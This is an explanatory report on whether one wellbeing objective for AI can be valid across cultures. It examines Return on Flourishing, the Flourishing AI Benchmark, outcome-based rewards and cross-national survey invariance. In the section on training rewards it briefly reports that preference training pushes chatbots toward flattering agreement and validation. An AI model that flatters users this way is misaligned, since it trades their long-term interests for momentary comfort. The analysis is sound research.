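# Can a single wellbeing objective for AI be valid across cultures?

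## What would an AI need in order to pursue wellbeing as an objective?

Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for that person. Psychologists, economists and statistics offices have tried for decades to measure it, mostly through surveys, and many governments now publish the results alongside income and employment figures. More recently, some AI researchers have proposed using similar measures to judge AI systems by whether people's lives improve, or to train the systems towards that result. One AI system may serve people in a hundred countries at once, so it matters a good deal whether a survey answer of 7 out of 10 from someone in Mexico City means the same as a 7 from someone in Osaka.

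### From a concept to a measure to an objective

For an AI to pursue a wellbeing score, someone has to decide what wellbeing is (the concept), find a procedure that turns it into a number (the measure), and have the system raise that number (the objective). Each step can go wrong even when the other two are fine.

Suppose a care home manager wants her residents to live well. She decides that this means being comfortable, so she buys better beds and has the staff do everything. Several residents hate it because they wanted to keep cooking and walking to the shop alone. Her concept of wellbeing was wrong, but a questionnaire about comfort would not reveal this, because the residents are comfortable.

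Now suppose she has the right concept of wellbeing, and once a month a nurse asks each resident to rate their life from 0 to 10. The measure fails for one man, who grew up in a family where nobody complained and answers 8 even though he cries most nights.

Or suppose the concept is right and the answers are honest, but then the manager ties the nurses' bonuses to the average score. The nurses start asking on Sunday afternoons, just after the grandchildren have visited. The objective has failed, because the average goes up without anyone's life changing.

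Ordinary vocabulary makes the steps easy to confuse. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* that people use the word "happiness" for a feeling, for the answer to a survey question, and for whatever they ultimately try to maximise. To infer wellbeing from survey answers, researchers have to make the strong assumptions that the order of the questions makes no systematic difference, that people who refuse the survey resemble those who take it, and that respondents use the scale in the same way. They also have to assume that one person's wellbeing can be compared with another's at all.

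Even the period of life that a survey answer covers is uncertain. Benjamin and colleagues give the example of economists who use survey answers to estimate what unemployment costs a person in money. The estimate is a one-time cost if the answers reflect how life is going right now, but a yearly cost, and so many times higher in total, if they reflect the person's whole lifetime. An AI that had to trade a user's present against their future would need to know which reading is correct. Marriage researchers, gerontologists, personality psychologists and others developed the questions between the 1920s and the 1970s for purposes other than guiding an AI.

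### Four uses of a wellbeing score

The most direct use of a wellbeing score is as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, each model output gets a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers already train chatbots on a crude approximation of a wellbeing score. People compare two answers from a single session and pick the one they prefer. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for wellbeing, argues that these labels favour whatever soothes the user in the moment, often agreement and validation. The data rarely include whether the user was better off a month later.

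A score can also serve as a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) put 1,229 questions to 28 language models and had other language models grade the free-text answers for how well they support a good life. A benchmark like this doesn't measure what happens to people who follow the advice. The paper also explicitly excludes cultural differences from its scope.

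Companies also use product metrics, tracking a number across users and keeping whichever version of the product raises it. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025) reports that recommender systems, which choose the next video or post, usually optimize for clicks, viewing time or views, and often leave out satisfaction or emotional stability. *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay by AI researchers in The Gradient, offers a plausible reason. Time on a site is easy to record, but a sense of meaning or the quality of a friendship depends on the rest of the user's life, most of which the app has no data on.

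Finally, a score can help people decide whether to approve or fund an AI system. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose a score called Return on Flourishing, which divides the change in flourishing that a system causes by the resources it uses. They deny that it is a "ready-made universal reward function", but they also add a flourishing term to the objective of future AI systems.

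These uses differ greatly in how strongly they optimize the score, and stronger optimization requires a better score. A funding board compares a few proposals and can question a score that looks odd. Training makes an enormous number of small adjustments to raise the score, and people check almost none of them.

Suppose a wellbeing score is the sum of true wellbeing and an unrelated error, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If someone picks the better-scoring of two options, the score will overstate that option's true value by about 0.4 on average. If they pick the best-scoring of a thousand, it will overstate it by about 2.3. The questionnaire hasn't changed, but a wider search finds options whose errors raise their scores more. True wellbeing still rises in this example, by half as much as the score. This is the mild case, because the errors are random, whereas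 the nurses in the care home could produce errors on purpose.

The ranking of uses by pressure can also change. If billions of dollars came to depend on Return on Flourishing, applicants would work hard to raise their scores, and the funding board would have a problem much like the trainer's.

### The survey questions

Most proposals draw their concept of wellbeing, and often their data, from four kinds of survey question. These questions correspond roughly to different theories of what makes a life good.

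Official statisticians mostly measure wellbeing by asking about life satisfaction. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, gives this wording in its guide *Core and extended survey modules* (2025): "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). Psychologists often prefer the longer Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS), in which people rate their agreement with five statements about their life.

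To answer the Cantril ladder question, which the social researcher Hadley Cantril published in 1965, people imagine a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom is the worst possible. They then say which step they feel they stand on now. Gallup, the American polling company, considers it an advantage that each person defines the two ends for themselves. The World Happiness Report, which ranks countries by their average step on the ladder, calls the question "both democratic and universal" because people decide for themselves what matters in a life.

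It may be too strong to call any wellbeing measure universal. Lund University describes an experiment with 1,500 British adults in which the ladder question often brought wealth and power to mind. This suggests that the question may not measure what it is meant to even within one country, before any translation. Experts also disagree about which single question is best. *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* (Lomas, Koga and colleagues, 2026) notes that the OECD recommends life satisfaction while the World Happiness Report uses the ladder, and that an earlier analysis found the average of the two gave a clearer picture than either alone.

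Questions about recent feelings cover the previous day rather than a person's overall judgment of their life. Gallup (2019) lists "Did you feel well-rested yesterday?" and "Did you smile or laugh a lot yesterday?" among its items. The OECD has a version that rates feelings such as happy, worried, calm and sad from 0 to 10, and warns against using it in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people. One person's previous day may have been unusual, and only a large sample evens that out, so an AI product that asked a single user would mostly learn about that particular day.

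Multi-domain flourishing questionnaires cover several parts of life separately. Harvard's Human Flourishing Program uses twelve questions, two for each of six domains: happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning, character, relationships, and financial stability. People rate statements such as "I am content with my friendships and relationships" and how often they worry about "safety, food, or housing", with 10 for never. The life satisfaction question is one of the twelve. For the character items, people grade their own virtue. One of these items, in a copy from the American college association CIC, begins "I always act to promote good in all circumstances", and a modest person and a boastful one of equal virtue could answer it very differently. The programme's director and his co-workers accept that any such list is incomplete. They write in *The design and analysis architecture of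 the Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) that if flourishing is a state in which every aspect of a life is good, then every measure of it is partial.

Three large surveys supply most of the international data in the rest of this report. The Gallup World Poll, which began in 2005, surveys a new sample of more than 100,000 people in about 140 countries and territories each year, typically around 1,000 per country. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) notes that the poll always includes the ladder question but asked about life satisfaction only between 2007 and 2010, and only in some countries.

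The World Values Survey is older, dating to 1981, and covers over 120 countries, with an eighth wave planned for 2024 to 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)* page. Its life satisfaction scale starts at 1 instead of 0 and runs from "completely dissatisfied" to "completely satisfied", as worded in IHSN's *Satisfaction with your life (V23)*.

The Global Flourishing Study is newer and collected most of its first wave in 2023. It surveys the same group of over 200,000 people in 22 countries and one territory every year, so researchers can see how individuals change. It includes both the ladder and life satisfaction, but its interviewers tell people to keep the ladder in mind while they answer the satisfaction question.

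Governments became interested in this kind of data because they were dissatisfied with gross domestic product as a measure of progress. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) traces this interest to a 2009 commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, which urged statistics offices to ask people about their own wellbeing. The OECD launched a wellbeing framework in 2011 and published its first guidelines for such questions in 2013, when few member countries were asking them. By 2023, close to 90% of member countries collected life satisfaction data in national household surveys. Some governments now use the results to draw up budgets or weigh a policy's costs and benefits, which is fairly close to using a wellbeing score to approve an AI system.

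### Four requirements for a score that works across cultures

For one objective to be valid across cultures, four things have to hold.

1. The measure captures the same concept everywhere. Translation alone can break this. The OECD warns translators that a question on whether the things people do are "worthwhile" must not turn into a question on whether life is worth living, and that in some languages the word for pain suggests only the physical kind. The concept may also have local parts that a common questionnaire leaves out. The Human Flourishing Program itself recommends assessing culturally and religiously specific aspects of wellbeing alongside the universal ones, which is hard to do with a single score.

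2. The numbers have the same starting point and the same unit. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers both measure temperature, but they put zero in different places and their degrees differ in size. Groups of people may differ in the same way. Write a person's expected score as *a* + *b* × wellbeing, where *a* is the starting point of the person's group (the intercept) and *b* is the size of its unit (the loading). An AI that tries to raise the total for a fixed set of people can live with different values of *a*, because they cancel out when it compares before with after. Different values of *b* will mislead it: where *b* is large, the same real improvement earns more points, so that is where the effort goes. An AI with instructions to help the worst-off first needs *a* to match too, or it may pick the wrong people. Statisticians check for such differences with tests of measurement invariance.

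3. The people affected can be given a justification for the weights. A score with several parts needs a weight for each. Hilliard and colleagues added faith and spirituality to Harvard's six domains, partly on the strength of research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. A devout family in Lagos may find that overdue. An atheist in Prague may ask why it should affect an assistant's grade at all, and better data won't answer her. The World Happiness Report objects that the weights in such indexes reflect the interests of the teams who build them, and it prefers the ladder because each respondent does the weighing. That helps, but somebody still has to decide how a gain for one person counts against a loss for another. Ruan and colleagues include both sorts of weight in their formulas and concede that they have not calibrated them.

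4. The score stays tied to wellbeing once a system pursues it. The Gradient recalls what happened with clicks, where platforms became very good at keeping people hooked, and with standardised tests, where pupils can score high without learning to think critically. Wellbeing answers look at least as easy to push around. The OECD tells survey designers not to place its core questions right after anything that stirs strong emotions, because a few earlier questions can colour the answers. An assistant that has been talking with someone for an hour has far more influence than a few earlier questions. Surveys can't reveal much about this danger, since a survey interviewer normally has no stake in a high answer.

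A score may meet only some of these requirements, and how much that matters depends on how the score is used. A company choosing between two versions of an assistant only for users in Kenya doesn't need a common scale with Sweden, although Kenya itself has many cultures, but it does need a score that its own product can't inflate. A funding board with projects in both countries needs the common scale, but it can check other evidence when a result seems strange. A developer who trains one model for everybody on one reward needs all four requirements to be met and has the least chance to notice when one isn't.

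## Which wellbeing objectives have been proposed for AI, and how is the score computed?

The most detailed wellbeing objective for AI so far is Return on Flourishing (RoF). Keyun Ruan and Jonathan Teubner of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program published it in August 2026 with John Bremen of WTW, a consulting and insurance firm. They think AI developers pursue adoption, engagement and financial return without checking whether anyone's life gets better. They propose a series of formulas instead, and almost every one involves a choice that people from different cultures could reasonably make differently.

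### Return on Flourishing, step by step

The calculation begins with one person's state in six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. These differ somewhat from the domains in Harvard's twelve-question survey. Life satisfaction is now part of the emotional dimension, and meaning is part of the spiritual one. Character is no longer a separate domain and appears mainly as "moral agency" among the spiritual indicators. Ecosystem health is new. Ruan and colleagues defend the survey's original domains on the ground that people value them in nearly every culture studied. That may be true, but the argument doesn't cover the planetary dimension or the parts of the spiritual one that go beyond meaning and character.

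Each dimension combines survey answers with records that organisations already keep, because surveys are slow and expensive and companies adopt AI quickly. The authors suggest using measures such as sickness absence for physical wellbeing, and divorce and birth rates for relational wellbeing. They warn that some of these figures are ambiguous. For example, more people using support services may mean that more people are struggling or that help has become easier to get. Divorce rates seem harder to interpret across cultures, because a country's rate can be low when marriages are happy or when laws and families keep unhappy wives from leaving.

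An unspecified function then combines the six dimensions into *F*ᵢ, the flourishing of person *i*. To get from one person to a population of *N* people, the authors add everyone up:

*F* = ω₁*F*₁ + ω₂*F*₂ + … + ω_N*F*_N

Here each ω is a weight on a person, which lets a planner count gains for the badly off more heavily. The paper then gives an "expanded form":

*F* = ω₁PW + ω₂EW + ω₃FW + ω₄RW + ω₅SW + ω₆PLW

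The capital letters stand for the six dimensions in the order above, and the six weights add up to 1. In the first formula ω weighted people, but here it weights dimensions. So ω₁ might be the extra weight that a poor widow gets in the first formula, but in the second it is the importance of physical health. How much her gain counts against a rich man's gain is a separate moral question from how much health counts against friendship. With separate symbols, *w* for people and *v* for dimensions, the combined formula would be *F* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ Σⱼ *v*ⱼ*D*ᵢⱼ, where *D*ᵢⱼ is how person *i* is doing in dimension *j*.

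Suppose an AI scheduling system at a factory gives people better-paid evening shifts. Ana gains 2 points of financial wellbeing and loses 1 point of relational wellbeing, while Ben gains 1 and loses 3. If both people and both dimensions get a weight of one half, Ana is up by 0.5 and Ben is down by 1, so *F* falls by 0.25 and the system counts as a failure. If finances instead count for 0.8 and relationships for 0.2, *F* rises by 0.8. If the dimensions stay equal but Ana, who is poorer, gets a weight of 0.8 and Ben gets 0.2, *F* rises by 0.2. Either change turns the failure into a success, and many people would accept one but reject the other.

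The dimension weights are also the same for everybody, so money counts as much relative to spiritual life for a monk as for a stockbroker. A planner could let each community choose its own weights, but then two people with identical lives in different places would get different scores. The dimension weights have to add up to 1, but the weights on people do not. If each person has a weight of 1, *F* is a total, and it goes up when more people are born even if nobody is better off.

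RoF itself is the change in flourishing divided by the resources spent:

RoF = Δ*F* / *C* = (*F*ₜ₊₁ − *F*ₜ) / *C*ₜ

The score is meant to credit a system only with the change it caused, but the formula subtracts flourishing before the AI was introduced from flourishing afterward. If a recession ends in the meantime, the formula counts the recovery as the AI's effect. In the paper's worked example, an imaginary service company introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs in stages over twelve months, so that the units that start later can serve as a comparison group. The formula ought to include that comparison, because it separates the AI's effect from other changes.

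Dividing by cost can also rank a small project above one that does far more good. A project that raises *F* by 1 for $10 has an RoF of 0.1, while one that raises it by 50 for $1,000 has an RoF of 0.05. Preferring the first is fine if the money can pay for a hundred copies of it, but often it can't. Across countries, the ratio will tend to favour places with low wages, because the same programme costs less in Dhaka than in Zurich. Many people would welcome that, provided a point on *F* represents as much flourishing in Dhaka as in Zurich.

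The last formula puts flourishing into the objective of an AI system:

*R* = αΠ + β*F*

Π is whatever the system pursues today, such as profit, engagement or output, and α and β are weights. Once artificial general intelligence (AGI) has made production abundant, the authors expect β to approach 1, so that flourishing becomes the dominant objective. But a β near 1 doesn't make flourishing dominant unless α also shrinks, and they set no rule for α. The units also matter. If Π is in dollars and *F* is in survey points, with both weights at 1, a dollar of profit counts as much as a point of flourishing.

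Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that RoF is unfinished. They say it is not a ready-made universal reward function, and they describe its equations as normative, meaning that they express what ought to count and don't come from data. They want trials in real businesses before anyone relies on RoF for high-stakes decisions, and they add approval rules to stop a gain in one dimension from hiding a serious loss in another. Still, their paper calls flourishing a "governing objective function for AI systems", and an engineer could try to train a system on a formula like *R*, so it seems fair to judge *R* as an objective too.

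Governments already have a simpler score, the WELLBY, which British Treasury guidance covered in 2021. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. Ruan and colleagues object that a single summary answer can conceal damage to particular parts of a life. Like the ladder, a WELLBY needs no dimension weights, but it depends even more on everyone using the 0 to 10 scale in the same way.

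### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

RoF requires data on people's lives, which take months or years to collect. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Hilliard and colleagues introduced in July 2025, requires only a model's answers. Its seven dimensions are Harvard's six plus faith.

According to the paper's breakdown, about 69% of the original 1,229 questions have a fixed correct answer. Many come from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge for language models. MMLU's moral scenarios make up 21.8% of the benchmark and ask what is clearly wrong by ordinary American moral standards, so a model could lose points for character by following another country's moral conventions. Anatomy, medicine and nutrition questions make up another 22.1%. The finance questions include a personal finance quiz from the Council for Economic Education, and some of the relationship questions come from a practice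 exam for marriage and family therapists. The paper acknowledges that the mix mostly reflects which datasets were easy to get.

A language model grades each free-text answer in the role of an expert, such as a financial professional. It answers 25 yes-or-no questions about the response, such as whether it is actionable. Each yes adds or subtracts points, and promoting harmful behaviour subtracts 100. Raw totals range from −103 to 32.5. The benchmark changes negative totals to 0 and multiplies the rest by 100/32.5, so a raw total of 13 becomes a score of 40. An answer that only defers to someone else or avoids the question also gets the minimum score. In a family where parents have a say in big decisions, "talk to your parents first" may be good advice, but the grading model could easily mistake it for avoiding the question.

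Judges for the other dimensions can also grade the same answer if they find it relevant. For example, if someone asks how to invest their retirement savings and the model suggests discussing it with their family, the relationships judge may also score the answer.

Each dimension therefore has three scores: one for the fixed-answer questions, one for its own free-text questions, and one for relevant answers to other dimensions' questions. The benchmark combines them with a geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product. OpenAI's o3, which ranked first in July 2025, scored 74, 43 and 25 for faith, giving a combined score of 43. The benchmark then combines the seven dimension scores in the same way, using the seventh root.

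Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that strength in one area can't mask weakness in another, but it only partly prevents this. Six scores of 90 and one of 30 have an ordinary average of 81.4 and a geometric mean of 76.9. A model can therefore do terribly in one of the seven areas and still get a respectable overall score, unless its score in that area is near zero.

The geometric mean has a larger effect on what developers would work on. In the same example, one more point in the weak dimension raises the total about three times as much as one more point in a strong one. The seven dimensions have equal weights, but a point gained in the weakest raises the score most. In July 2025 the weakest dimension was faith, which averaged 35 across the 28 models, while finances averaged 81. Without the faith dimension, o3's overall score would have been 78 instead of 72.

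Atheists might object to the faith dimension, and so might others. Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Harvard programme, regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing, like family, work and education. Hilliard and colleagues themselves say that he doesn't count it as a separate component of flourishing.

### Who runs the benchmark, and what it finds now

Gloo, an American technology company, directed the research and publishes the results. The company serves "missional organizations" with technology, marketing and donor services, and has its own "values-aligned AI platform", according to the launch announcement, *New Flourishing AI Benchmark Measures Performance of Top LLMs*. BigDATAwire reported that Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, was Gloo's executive chair at the launch. Most of the original benchmark's authors worked for Gloo or Valkyrie Intelligence, and the contributors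 included staff of Biblica, a Bible publisher.

Gloo has a commercial interest in the results. Churches are among the intended audience for a Christian version of the benchmark, and poor scores for mainstream models would give them a reason to look for alternatives. In the December 2025 round, the only model that did better on the Christian version than on the general one was a DeepSeek model with Gloo's own guardrails. The scores may still be correct, but Gloo's interest in them is a reason for someone else to run the test.

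The scores from July 2025 are now mostly of historical interest because the questions have been revised. A panel of specialists found too many fixed-answer items about faith and character, as well as some culturally sensitive items. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revised set has 807 questions, 57% of them free-text. o3 scored 84 on the new set, up from 72 on the old one, but because the questions changed, the difference can't be read as twelve points of progress in supporting human flourishing.

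Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (June 2026) covers 36 models. The top scorers on the general version of the benchmark were GPT OSS 120B, which OpenAI lets anyone download, and the Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, all with 83 or 84. No model reached 90, the threshold for strong alignment, which Hilliard and colleagues concede is somewhat arbitrary. The June results were still the latest on the website of Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* in late November 2026.

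The Christian version uses the same questions and arithmetic as the general version, but the judges play Christian experts and use a different grading sheet. Skytland and colleagues give the example of someone struggling to forgive a close friend. One typical answer recommends journaling, therapy and time, and presents forgiveness as good for the person who forgives. This answer scores well on the general version but low on the Christian version, because it treats forgiveness as a way of coping and leaves out God, Scripture and reconciliation. An answer that quotes Ephesians and suggests prayer scores high on the Christian version.

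Average scores in June 2026 show where the two ideas of a good life diverge most:

| Dimension | General version | Christian version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Happiness | 82 | 66 | 16 |
| Meaning | 74 | 59 | 15 |
| Finances | 84 | 72 | 12 |
| Relationships | 84 | 75 | 9 |
| Character | 70 | 61 | 9 |
| Health | 81 | 75 | 6 |

Even the health score drops a few points, because the Christian judges also look for spiritual aspects of suffering. The finance score drops twice as much, because good budgeting advice seldom mentions stewardship or trust in God. The ranking of models changes too. In December 2025, two Grok models tied for first place on the general version with 85 but scored 63 on the Christian version, where a Qwen model came first with 70.

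Skytland and colleagues conclude that today's models have their own worldview, which they call procedural secularism: the models avoid religious commitments, put individual autonomy first and talk like therapists. That description seems broadly right, but the size of the drop in scores doesn't measure how secular the models are, because any answer without Scripture loses points on a grading sheet that rewards it. Scores would presumably drop on a Muslim or Confucian grading sheet too, and they might also drop on a strictly secular one.

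The scores are also less stable than whole numbers make them look. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the fixed-answer character questions fell from 83% in December to 37% in June. GPT OSS 120B has published weights, so the model shouldn't have changed, yet the scores on several of its faith answers rose from 0 to the 70s and 80s. Gloo doesn't know why its judge models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) began rating more of that model's answers as relevant to faith, and notes that it can't control behind-the-scenes changes to them.

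Gloo attributes the smaller average gap in June mainly to new models with small gaps, and counts GPT-5.2 among them. But Skytland and colleagues had already tested a GPT-5.2 in December. It scored 66 on the Christian version then and 78 in June. Given swings like these, a lead of three or four points is weak evidence that one model supports flourishing better than another.

### Rewards that wait for the outcome

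*Position* proposes that companies offer an opt-in mode, trained and evaluated on what happens to users days or weeks after a conversation. It cites research in which people readily followed an assistant's personal advice, but their wellbeing did not improve.

Its example is a user who keeps asking whether a romantic interest is losing interest. Answering "They're probably just busy" is kind and may be correct. By the tenth time, the same answer may be keeping the user from facing the truth, and rating answers one at a time won't detect that.

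The paper suggests several ways to compute a better reward. The one that needs the fewest resources is to score each answer for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user to live with uncertainty or to see the other person's side. Researchers would still have to show that those behaviours lead to better lives. A second option, which needs more resources, is to train another model to predict the outcome from half a conversation and use its prediction as the reward. The option that needs the most is to collect actual outcomes and prefer whole conversations that end in less regret or more clarity. For studies of the mode as a whole, the paper recommends existing questionnaires such as the Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS) and the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

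The proposal leaves more to the user than RoF or the benchmark does. Users choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, and they can overrule it. But the proposal still involves cultural choices. The paper lists "face-saving language" among the habits that please people now at the expense of later, and it praises mentors who say unwelcome things. Where people regard protecting someone's dignity as basic kindness, a blunt coach may do more harm than a tactful one. Regret and progress towards one's goals also measure how a life looks to the individual living it. A daughter who gives up a career to care for her father may make little progress by that standard, though she and her family may think she has done well. The paper does call for limits on harm to other people, and it acknowledges that labels and default settings can steer users even when a mode is optional.

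### What companies promise and what they count

Leading AI companies have begun to include user wellbeing in their model guidelines, but they describe it in words rather than with a formula. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that Anthropic's Claude models should attend to when they help someone: the person's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. The models should give "appropriate weight" to a user's long-term flourishing. They should also avoid flattering people or encouraging them to rely on the models in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Anthropic uses the document in training, so wellbeing influences what its models learn, but as one consideration to balance against others.

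Askell and colleagues recognise that a company could impose its own idea of a good life. To avoid this, they propose drawing on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life. They write that people often see manipulation and enforced isolation as corrosive, moralising as disrespectful, and honesty and support for a person's growth as signs of real care. This guidance is vague enough to apply in many cultures. But the approach isn't neutral, because it emphasises respect for the user's right to decide about their own life, and in some families such decisions belong to more than one person.

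OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the company's public rules for its models. OpenAI commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. But it doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity as their own goal. If models decided which instructions to follow based on what is good for society, the company says, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everyone. So when a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without lecturing about ethics, although a health judge on the Flourishing AI Benchmark might well give that answer a lower score.

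The closest thing to a wellbeing target in training concerns emotional dependence. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to notice when someone treats it as their main source of emotional support, and to encourage contact with other people and professional help. After an update in October 2025, the company counted 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standard. That figure measures the model's answers, as judged by internal tests and clinicians, and doesn't show whether lonely users became less lonely. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says its models maximise a wellbeing score, and *Position* finds that current alignment approaches don't make long-term wellbeing a training target.

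Companies try to raise their product metrics every day. *Position* lists conversation length and Net Promoter Score among these metrics, along with the clicks and viewing time familiar from recommender systems. Subscription and usage targets also reward another conversation, even when the user would be better off closing the app. To optimise for wellbeing, a platform would have to ask people how they are doing and then decide how to turn their answers into a number.

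Net Promoter Score shows how much that last decision can affect the result. Customers rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend a product. The score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or lower. If every customer in one country answers 8 and every customer in another answers 9, the two countries score 0 and 100. The second group may like the product much more, or people there may just give higher marks.

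## Do wellbeing questionnaires measure the same thing in every country?

When a survey asks only one question, the answers can't reveal whether people in one country really are better off or just give higher marks. A questionnaire with several questions gives researchers more to work with, because they can check whether the answers fit together in the same way everywhere. Much of this research has used the five statements of the SWLS:

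1. In most ways my life is close to my ideal.
2. The conditions of my life are excellent.
3. I am satisfied with my life.
4. So far I have gotten the important things I want in life.
5. If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing.

Answers usually run from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

### How the test works

The test gives each statement its own intercept and loading, and adds an error for whatever else affects that one answer, such as a misread word:

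answer = intercept + loading × latent wellbeing + error

For the SWLS, latent wellbeing means how satisfied the person is. The intercepts and loadings may differ from country to country.

Researchers can't observe latent wellbeing, so they have to work out the intercepts and loadings by comparing the statements with each other. Suppose people in two countries both average 5 on "I am satisfied with my life", but on the statement about living life over, the first country averages 4 and the second averages 3. If both statements worked the same way in both countries, the averages on living life over should match too. Because they don't, something besides satisfaction seems to be lowering the second country's answers to that statement, giving it a lower intercept there.

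Researchers estimate a statement's loading from how closely answers to it vary with answers to the other statements. If satisfied and dissatisfied people answer a statement very differently in one country but almost identically in another, its loading is smaller in the second country.

Researchers test for measurement invariance in three steps, and each step permits a further kind of comparison:

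- Configural invariance means that the questionnaire has the same structure everywhere. For the SWLS, all five statements reflect one underlying thing, although the loadings and intercepts can be anything. This doesn't yet allow anyone to compare numbers.
- Metric invariance means that the loadings are equal too. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether income goes with a bigger difference in life satisfaction in Brazil than in Poland. They can also compare changes over time, as long as each country's intercepts stay put between surveys.
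- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal as well. Only then can researchers compare average levels and say that people in Brazil are more satisfied than people in Poland.

To run the test, researchers first find the loadings and intercepts that best reproduce each country's answers. They then repeat the fit with the loadings required to be the same in every country, and finally with the intercepts required to be the same too. Each restriction makes the model fit the data worse, so they have to decide how much worse is acceptable.

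The basic measure of misfit is a number called chi-square (χ²). It grows with the number of people in the survey, so in a very large survey even a trivial difference between countries will look significant. Researchers therefore rely more on other indices, especially the comparative fit index (CFI):

CFI = 1 − (χ² − *df*) for the model / (χ² − *df*) for a baseline

Here *df* is the model's degrees of freedom, which is roughly the misfit to expect from chance alone. The baseline is a deliberately bad model that treats the statements as unrelated. A perfect model has a CFI of 1, and researchers usually want about .95. A second index, the RMSEA, measures misfit per degree of freedom, and lower values are better.

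Researchers who survey many countries often use limits that Rutkowski and Svetina derived from simulations in 2014. Forcing the loadings to match across countries should lower the CFI by no more than about .020 and raise the RMSEA by no more than about .030. Forcing the intercepts to match as well should lower the CFI by no more than another .010 and raise the RMSEA by no more than another .015. These limits are conventions, so a result just outside one is weak evidence that the questionnaire works differently across countries.

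### The SWLS in 65 nations

*Life satisfaction around the world* (Swami, Stieger and colleagues, 2025) tested the SWLS in more nations than any earlier study. It used answers from 56,968 adults in 65 nations and 40 languages, collected in a survey about body image and nature. Six countries used more than one language version, so the analysis has 72 national groups.

The structure held everywhere. The other results depended on which groups the team compared:

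| Groups compared | Fall in CFI with equal loadings (limit about .020) | Further fall in CFI with equal intercepts (limit about .010) | Rise in RMSEA with equal intercepts (limit about .015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 national groups | .022 | .108 | .050 |
| 40 languages | .015 | .087 | .047 |
| Women, men and other genders | .002 | .003 | .001 |
| Three age groups | .001 | .008 | .009 |

For the national groups, the misfit beyond chance was about 1,400 when loadings and intercepts could both differ, 3,200 with equal loadings and 12,100 with equal intercepts, compared with around 82,500 for the baseline model. Requiring equal loadings therefore added about 2% of the baseline figure, slightly more than the limit allows, and raised the RMSEA by only .005. Swami and colleagues count that as a pass, which seems fair. Requiring equal intercepts added nearly another 11%, about ten times the limit,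 which would fail under any reasonable cut-off.

The scale worked much more consistently across gender and age groups than across countries. The national samples were very different. All 360 people in the Japanese sample were women, with an average age of 49, while the Indonesian sample averaged 20. If men and women, or young and old, had used the scale very differently, that might have explained the failure across countries. Gender and age probably don't explain it, although the tests for them pooled everyone together and could have missed a difference that exists in only a few countries.

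The study's samples also don't represent their nations, because the researchers recruited whoever was available, mostly online, during the pandemic. By mistake, 17 of the 72 groups got a 5-point scale instead of the 7-point one. The researchers converted those answers, so a 1 became 1.2 and a 5 became 6.8. The mistake probably did little harm, because the two formats passed a test for equal intercepts.

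Reliability is a bigger worry in a few places. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's total scores that comes from what the statements have in common, and the rest is noise. The median was .85, and the highest was .93, in Japan. The lowest was .47, for the Arabic version in the United Arab Emirates, which means that more than half of the variation in scores there was noise.

The intercepts also differed between language versions within countries. None of the six countries with several versions had fully equal intercepts across them, though Canada, China and India came close. These differences don't show that language itself changes how people answer, because different people took each version. In the Philippines, the English sample contained no women, while the Tagalog sample was 73% women. English-speaking Canadians averaged 25 years old and used the 5-point scale, while French-speaking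 Canadians averaged 38 and used the 7-point one. A better study would give both versions to the same bilingual people.

### Which statements cause the trouble

*Measurement Invariance of the Satisfaction with Life Scale Across 26 Countries*, an earlier study by Jang, Kim and colleagues, reached much the same result with a very different sample, 7,004 managers surveyed between about 2003 and 2005. The scale's structure and loadings held across countries, but requiring equal intercepts lowered the comparative fit index (CFI) by .072.

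They also tested the intercepts one statement at a time. Only two of the five statements, "I am satisfied with my life" and "close to my ideal", worked similarly enough across the 26 countries.

The last two statements ask about a person's past. Jang and colleagues describe 2006 research by the psychologist Shigehiro Oishi in which Chinese students agreed with these statements less than American students did, even after allowing for overall satisfaction. Oishi suggested that many East Asians play down their achievements out of modesty. People who keep raising their standards may also find their past achievements lacking. Swami and colleagues suspect the word "excellent" causes problems in the second statement, since a person can be content with conditions that are merely fine, and translators may not find an equally strong word.

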